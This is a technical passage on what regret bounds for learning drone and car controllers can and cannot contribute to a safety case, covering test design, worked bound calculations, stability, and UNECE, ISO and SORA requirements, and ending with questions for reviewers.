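Each condition should last several times longer than the controller's memory, which was 8.3 seconds in the earlier example. Comparing two controllers takes longer. Separating the gains of 0.54 and 0.9 by three standard errors in normally distributed gusts would take about 1,000 steps with each controller, or 100 seconds at ten steps a second. Detecting a difference of 5% would take around half an hour with each. A car that spends 20 steps on each patch of ice would need 50 crossings to collect 1,000 steps.

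Replaying both controllers on the same log removes most of this random variation, but the results depend on the model. Real flights and replays are therefore both worth doing, the flights for the main comparison and the replays for the details.

The most important baseline is the same controller with learning switched off. Other baselines should include a well-tuned fixed-gain controller, a worst-case design and a good conventional adaptive controller. Test reports that give regret should also state the benchmark class, the loss weights and the benchmark's own loss. To check how fast regret grows, an engineer can compare flights of different lengths in similar wind. If regret grows like √T, a flight four times as long should have about twice the regret.

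A learner with too small a step size does no better than the same controller without learning, as Zhou and Tzoumas found with step sizes of 0.01 or less in simulations of a cart that balances a pole. With a step size of 1 and few wave-shaped functions, the learner's estimates overshot and left a lasting error. Weights that jump between their allowed limits are a clearer sign that the step size is too large.

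A step size that works in simulation may be too large for a real vehicle with noisy sensors. Zhou and colleagues used a step size of 0.1 in simulation and 0.02 on the Crazyflie. They also warn of *bursting*, a problem in adaptive control in which errors suddenly grow after a quiet period. In calm conditions the data provide little information about some weights, which can drift unnoticed until the conditions change. A test should therefore include a long calm stretch followed by a sudden gust, and log the weights.

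A controller can have a low tracking error even when its feedback is too strong. Colombo and colleagues, whose controller has a guarantee on tracking error but not on regret, list rapid changes in thrust and torque, higher energy use and motors at their limits as typical signs of overly strong feedback. They measure aggressiveness by how much the command changes for a given error. For a 1.5 kg drone with a position gain of 10 s⁻², an error of 10 cm changes the thrust by 1.5 N, about a tenth of what it needs to hover. If a learner lowers the tracking error by a centimetre but doubles the change in thrust for the same error, the engineer may prefer the old settings near people.

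An engineer can try other step sizes without risking the vehicle by rerunning the learner on the logged disturbances. The step size that performs best on one log may suit only that day's wind, so the final comparison needs a flight that was not used for tuning.

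## What a regret bound contributes to a safety case

Before a learning drone or car may operate near people, its developer usually has to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assessor then looks for gaps in the argument. Test results are easy to use as evidence, but a regret bound is harder to use because it limits the difference between two total losses, while the assessor wants to know how often the vehicle will hit something.

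### How long the trip has to be

Hebbar and Langbort state all the constants in their theorem, which makes it a convenient example. The benchmark is the best constant command, and the regret after T steps is at most

(2LD²/γ) (√(T(1 + 4κ²)) + 2κ).

Here D is the furthest the vehicle can get from the origin under the allowed commands and disturbances, and the slope of the loss within that distance is at most LD. For the loss (L/2)x², the largest loss in one step is LD²/2. The system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + w(t) has κ = 1 and γ = 0.1 without feedback, so the bound becomes 20LD²(√(5T) + 2).

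Average regret can never exceed the largest possible loss, so a bound above that loss gives no information. At 50 steps a second, the bound takes about 8,200 steps, or 163 seconds, to fall below the largest possible loss. It takes about 800,000 steps, or nearly four and a half hours, to fall below a tenth of that loss, and most small drones would run out of battery long before then.

Almost all of this wait comes from the vehicle's dynamics. If the drone could jump to any position at each step, gradient descent would have regret of at most 1.5LD²√T, according to a result that Hebbar and Langbort cite. That bound becomes informative after nine steps. The dynamics multiply the bound by about 30, and the wait grows with the square of that factor.

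The bound takes longer to become informative when the control loop runs faster. If γ = 0.1 describes the drone at ten steps a second, the 8,200 steps take almost 14 minutes. At 50 steps a second, the same drone's errors shrink by only about 2% per step, and the bound needs about an hour. Stronger feedback shortens the wait. Adding a fixed gain of 0.54 underneath the learner raises γ to 0.64 and cuts the wait from 8,200 steps to 220. The benchmark is then the best constant added to that feedback.

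Actual regret is usually far below a worst-case bound. Suppose the small system starts on target in a steady wind of 0.2, with commands of at most 0.2 and the loss x². D is then 4 and the largest possible loss is 16. With the theorem's step size for 8,200 steps, Hebbar and Langbort's algorithm has a total regret of about 2,000, or 0.25 per step. The bound is 131,000, or 16 per step.

Even so, an assessor might not like this flight. The step size is so small that the drone drifts 1.9 units downwind within a second and then takes 14 seconds to halve the drift, which the average over the whole flight does not show.

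### Room for crashes

Suppose a theorem limits regret over T steps to √T, and a crash adds 50 to the loss. A ten-minute flight at 50 steps a second has 30,000 steps, so regret can be at most 173. If the controller otherwise loses as much as the benchmark, the bound allows up to three more crashes than the benchmark has. On a flight a hundred times as long, the limit is 1,732, which allows up to 34 more. The longer flight therefore has a tenth of the limit on average regret, but the bound allows about eleven times as many extra crashes.

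An assessor may measure safety in crashes per flight hour. The crash rate this bound allows falls as the flight gets longer, but it reaches one crash per 10,000 hours only after about 820,000 years of flight.

A bound that grows exactly as √T is also loose. With Hebbar and Langbort's constants for the small system, the bound after 30,000 steps equals the total loss from about 15,600 steps at the largest possible loss per step. If reaching the distance D counts as a crash, the bound would allow the drone to be in that state for more than half the flight.

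Raising the crash penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the bound grows with the steepness of the loss. Multiplying the penalty by ten makes the loss about ten times steeper near an obstacle, so a limit of 10√T and a penalty of 500 still allow three crashes in ten minutes. Like the theorems, this calculation assumes that the drone keeps flying after each crash.

A controller with a poor bound may never crash, since these figures are not forecasts. But the developer then needs another reason to expect that it won't crash, and that reason belongs in the safety case.

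### The benchmark's own loss

A controller can have zero regret and still hit obstacles if the best benchmark policy hits them too, as on the slalom course. Martin and colleagues point out that, in general, policy-regret methods do not guarantee that the benchmark has a low loss.

An engineer can close this gap before the flight by finding one policy in the class with a known limit on its loss, because the best policy's loss can be no higher. For the small system with the loss x² + u², a gain of 0.9 keeps the loss at each step to at most 1.81 times the squared disturbance. If no gust exceeds 0.2 and the drone starts on target, the loss is at most about 0.072 per step, or 2,172 over ten minutes. Adding a regret limit of 173 shows that the learning controller's total loss is at most 2,345 in any wind within that gust limit.

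This total averages 0.078 per step, so the root-mean-square drift over the flight can't exceed 0.28 units. An assessor could compare that figure with the accuracy the inspection requires.

The bound is still very weak evidence about collisions. The same total would permit 46 crashes at 50 each, or a single excursion of 48 units. The bound does show that learning can't make the drone's average performance much worse than it would be with a fixed gain the assessor may already have accepted. I expect most assessors to find this the most persuasive use of the bound, provided the accepted gain is in the benchmark class.

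### Regret and stability

Assessors usually ask whether a controller is stable before they ask how well it performs. Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues (2022) connect the two questions in *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems*. They call regret against the clairvoyant controller *linear* if it grows at most in proportion to T for every allowed disturbance. For a fixed linear gain on a fixed linear vehicle, they prove that regret is linear if and only if the vehicle is stable, meaning it returns to its target when the wind stops.

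A stable vehicle in bounded wind stays within a bounded distance of its target, so its loss per step is bounded and its total loss grows at most linearly with time. Without stability, the total loss can grow faster than linearly. In the small system, for example, a gain of −0.1 cancels the natural decay and gives x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t), so a steady wind of 0.2 moves the drone another 0.2 at every step. With the loss x², the average loss per step is about 130 after 100 steps and 13,000 after 1,000.

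Sublinear regret is a stronger property than linear regret, so it also implies stability for such a gain. An engineer would check a fixed gain directly, since the small system is stable whenever 0.9 − k lies between −1 and 1. This implication would be more useful for a learning controller, whose stability is harder to check, but the theorem doesn't cover learning controllers because it requires gains that don't depend on the vehicle's past states and commands. Karapetyan and colleagues leave adaptive policies to later work.

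They cover gains that change on a schedule. Linear regret then still implies stability, under some further conditions on the vehicle. The converse can fail, because errors may shrink too slowly to limit the total loss.

The loss has to grow at least as fast as the squared state. Karapetyan and colleagues show what can go wrong with a *discounted* loss, which gives later steps less and less weight and is common in reinforcement learning. Suppose an unstable drone's drift grows by 10% per step, and the loss gives each step's squared drift 0.8 times the weight of the previous step's. Starting from a drift of 1, the drone is almost 14,000 units away after 100 steps, yet the sum of its discounted losses stays below 32 however long the flight lasts.

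A loss that leaves out part of the state can hide instability in the same way. If the loss penalises position but not heading, a drone could spin faster and faster on the spot without increasing the loss. Karapetyan and colleagues also note that their argument needs at least one stabilising policy among the benchmarks. Without one, a controller could match the best benchmark even though both are unstable.

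### Other kinds of guarantee

Developers can offer several other mathematical guarantees for a controller. The table compares what each one promises when its assumptions hold.

| Guarantee | Promise | Main assumptions | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret bound | Total loss close to that of the best benchmark policy on the same trip | Limited disturbances, a good model, usually convex losses | The benchmark's loss, and when the extra loss occurs |
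| Worst-case control | Total loss at most a fixed multiple of the disturbance energy | A model with known limits on its error | How much better the vehicle could do in easy weather |
| Reachability | The vehicle never enters a forbidden region | A model, a disturbance limit and a known region | Performance, and anything beyond the limit |
| Statistical generalisation bound | A limit on the failure rate over new trips, with stated confidence | New trips resemble the sampled ones statistically | Any particular trip, and new kinds of weather |
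| Conformal prediction | An error stays below a margin with a stated probability | The new case is interchangeable with the recorded ones | Whether the controller can cope with an error of that size |

Reachability analysis is the most direct way to check for collisions. Suppose the corridor drone from the section on hard limits, with walls 1 m from the centre line and gusts of up to 0.3 m per step, is limited to commands of at most 0.1 m. A reachability calculation shows that the worst gusts can force it into a wall within seven steps, even from the centre. A regret bound wouldn't show this, because every benchmark policy would hit the wall too.

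The calculation requires much more computation as the number of state variables grows, and its result is only as reliable as the obstacle map and the assumed gust limit. Worst-case control requires less computation, but its guarantee is about total loss, so it leaves some of the same gaps as a regret bound. Unlike a regret bound, it gives the assessor a limit on total loss that doesn't depend on a benchmark.

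Generalisation bounds use a sample of trips. If a drone completes 1,000 independent flights in randomly drawn conditions without a crash, an assessor can be 95% confident that the chance of a crash on a new flight from the same distribution is below 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the drone crashes less than once per 10,000 hours, the assessor needs about 30,000 crash-free hours, assuming a constant crash rate. A hundred drones could complete these in 300 hours each, far less than the 820,000 years.

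This argument can also apply to a controller that learns in flight, as long as every flight starts with the same weights and learning rule. The sample then tests the whole procedure, including its early mistakes. If the weights carry over from one flight to the next, the thousandth flight tests a different controller from the first, and the simple calculation no longer applies.

Conformal prediction computes a margin from past errors. Suppose an engineer records the largest gust on each of 99 flights and takes the 95th smallest of these values. The largest gust on the next flight stays below that value with a probability of at least 95%, provided every order of the 100 flights was equally likely. The engineer could use the value as the gust limit in a hard-limit method. A 99.9% margin needs at least 999 flights. A change of season can break the assumption about order, and so can a change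 of controller, because the logged disturbance depends partly on how the vehicle flies.

### The case its proponents make

Supporters of regret bounds would say that this comparison gives too little weight to what the other guarantees can't do. The publisher's description of Hazan and Singh's textbook contrasts the field with control methods that aim to match an optimal strategy worked out in advance. It adds that the field's guarantees hold after a finite time and come with limits on the computing required.

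Two people who have worked on self-driving vehicles endorse the book. Drew Bagnell, of Carnegie Mellon University and the self-driving truck company Aurora, writes that the approach "leads to high performance in benign environments and resilience in adversarial ones". Shai Shalev-Shwartz, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, agrees with the book's criticism of random-noise and worst-case models. He says the book examines whether a controller can do nearly as well as if it could predict the noise.

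A regret bound doesn't require a probability distribution for the wind, and it covers a controller while the controller is changing, which few other guarantees do. Martin and colleagues found in simulation that minimising regret can outperform standard designs when the disturbances fit neither the random nor the worst-case assumption well.

But "nearly as well as if it could predict the noise" is true only in a limited sense, because the standard benchmark has to keep one policy for the whole trip. No learner can keep up with a clairvoyant controller in random wind, as the small system showed. "Resilience" here means a limit on extra loss, which may be exactly the right guarantee for a delivery company that wants to save energy in varied weather, but not for someone standing under the drone.

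### What the rules for cars ask for

In June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and show that their test environments are credible and that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor and report on its performance after deployment.

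The same rules exist as a global technical regulation, for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, and as UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The draft fails only if more than a fifth of them object.

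The draft rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to Japan's representative in a session report included in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore submit a regret bound as one piece of evidence, but would have to explain what it proves.

The rules use a competent and careful human driver as their benchmark. According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply this standard, and no single approach is presumed better than the others. A regret bound against the best linear gain doesn't show whether a controller meets the standard, because nobody knows how that gain compares with a careful driver on the same icy bend. The bound for a controller that asks a supervisor for help comes closer because it compares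 the controller with the supervisor, but it requires the controller to ask far too many questions for a real car.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes the industry standard UL 4600 as a framework of claims, supported by evidence and reasoning, that covers the vehicle, its infrastructure and the processes around it. ISO 5083 calls for proof of acceptable safety for specific features and environments, with several layers of verification and with monitoring after deployment. Regret theorems are well suited to stating the environment precisely, since each one needs an explicit disturbance limit.

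ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any component failing, because the system as designed can't handle a situation. The developer looks for conditions that trigger such hazards, tests the known ones and argues that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. A regret bound that holds for every disturbance sequence covers unknown conditions only if their effects fit into the disturbance term w(t) and stay below its limit. Black ice that the sensors mistake for wet asphalt changes the effect of steering, and a cyclist hidden by glare may never enter the model.

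ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI components in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the component, justify the data behind it, argue that the component meets the requirements and keep checking it in use. Regret bounds don't appear to have a formal role in any of these documents, but developers could use them alongside test results to support a claim about how the learning component performs.

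### What the risk method for drones asks for

Many aviation authorities assess riskier drone flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of regulators. The assessment starts with the operation rather than the controller. The operator works out the risk to people on the ground, based mainly on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and the risk of meeting other aircraft. These two risks determine a level of assurance, which sets how strictly the operator must meet a list of safety objectives.

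Some of the objectives require the operator to define the weather conditions in which the drone may fly, be able to measure them, and show that the drone is designed for them. A disturbance limit in a regret theorem can help define these conditions, but it limits prediction error per control step, and a pilot needs a limit on wind speed. To relate disturbance to wind speed, the engineer could fly the drone in measured wind and record the calculated disturbances.

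Under SORA, the operator must also explain how they will keep a drone that has lost control from flying into a busier neighbouring area. A regret bound can't help with that, because by then the drone has left the conditions the theorem assumes. An independent system that cuts the motors is much better evidence, as is a fenced-off inspection site, which lowers the ground risk however badly the controller flies.

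### Software that changes in operation

Vehicle regulators approve a particular version of the software. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that updates from AI functions not significantly change certified functions unless certification resumes. The meeting notes published with FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had already recorded the working party's view that a new version of AI-based software relevant to approval needs its own approval.

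According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a more recent UN document goes further and states that regulated safety systems don't learn incrementally in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer has to validate and assess again before releasing it as a controlled update.

Read literally, this would exclude any controller that keeps adjusting its weights on the road, but not a fixed design with a regret bound, such as a regret-optimal controller computed before the trip. The document covers motion control as well as perception, but a controller that adjusts a few weights in response to the wind is arguably closer to a conventional adaptive controller than to a retrained neural network. A developer could present the learning rule, its step size and the allowed range of weights as the approved software, and the current weights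 as operating data, like an estimate of the road's friction.

This argument is stronger if the weights return to approved values at the start of each trip and the developer shows that the vehicle stays within its hard limits for every permitted set of weights and every permitted change between them. The projection step already keeps the weights in range. A network that adjusts all its layers would be much harder to defend, because nobody can check how it behaves with every combination of weights.

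The rules may change. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a management system for AI that would control how manufacturers develop, test and change their models. The system would avoid the need to re-approve model updates, according to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs. UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the UN group on AI must submit a formal document by June 2027. A developer planning a car that keeps what it has learned between trips would be wise to talk to the approval authority before building it.

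China's mandatory standard for automated driving, which takes effect for new vehicle types in July 2027, requires a car to bring itself to a safe stop, if possible at the roadside, when something goes wrong and nobody takes over. The learner's regret bound doesn't cover that manoeuvre, so the developer has to show that the car can begin it from any state the learner may have steered it into.

### Regret as a warning sign

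Regulators also want measurements from vehicles in service. An October 2026 presentation by the European Commission, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reported tests of simple indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832.

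Engineers could log regret in the same way, recalculating it every few minutes from the recorded disturbances and investigating any sudden rise. A rise could mean that the step size no longer suits the wind, or that the car is still using a gain it learned on ice. It isn't clear whether anyone has checked how well regret predicts crashes. It may predict them poorly, because regret also falls when the benchmark does worse, so it can be reassuringly low in conditions where every policy performs badly.

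The monitor on calculated disturbances, described in the section on hard limits, probably gives a better warning. It needs no benchmark and shows directly when the vehicle is close to leaving the conditions the safety case covers.

### A safety case for the bridge drone

For the drone that photographs a bridge from 3 m away, the main claim in the safety case might be that it won't touch the bridge or fly over the path below in gusts up to a stated size. A hard-limit method supports this claim if the model, the assumed position error and the gust limit are all sound, and each needs its own evidence. Ground tests and small test commands check the model, and flights in measured wind check the gust limit. A monitor and a fallback controller deal with stronger gusts, and closing the path protects people if everything else fails.

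None of this relies on the regret bound, which supports a separate claim that the drone will take usable photographs in varied weather and won't do much worse on average than its old fixed-gain autopilot. This claim has some bearing on safety, because a drone that holds its line well needs fewer repeat flights and spends less time near its limits. The assessor could accept either this claim or the main one and reject the other, so it helps if the document keeps them apart.

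The bound can also help the developer design the drone, because it shows how damping, memory length and step size affect learning. Using it this way will probably lead to a better controller, even if regret doesn't appear in the final safety case.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who finds a regret bound in a safety case could ask the developer the following.

1. Which policies are in the benchmark class, and how much does the best of them lose in the worst weather the case covers?
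2. Does the class include a controller that an assessor has already accepted for this vehicle?
3. With all constants filled in, how long must a trip be before the bound falls below the largest possible loss? If the answer is longer than the battery lasts, the bound supports no claim about a single flight.
4. How many crashes would fit into the benchmark's loss and the regret limit together?
5. Does the bound still apply after a collision, a switch to the fallback controller or a takeover by a person?
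6. What evidence shows that the model, the sensors and the disturbances meet the theorem's assumptions on this vehicle? A perfect replay of the controller's own log doesn't count.
7. What does the vehicle do in the first second after a gust exceeds the assumed limit?
8. Is the software on the vehicle the algorithm in the theorem, with the same update rule and step size? Several published tests used a modified version.
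9. Does the loss discount later steps, or leave out any part of the state that could grow?
10. Do the hard limits hold for every set of weights the learner can reach, and while it moves from one set to another?
11. What does the vehicle keep from one trip to the next, and which changes would require a new approval?
12. How large was the regret in tests against other benchmarks? Renganathan and colleagues recommend comparing a controller with several policies in hindsight, because each can expose a different weakness.
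13. Which claims would fail if the developer deleted the regret bound? If any of them is about collisions, it needs other evidence.
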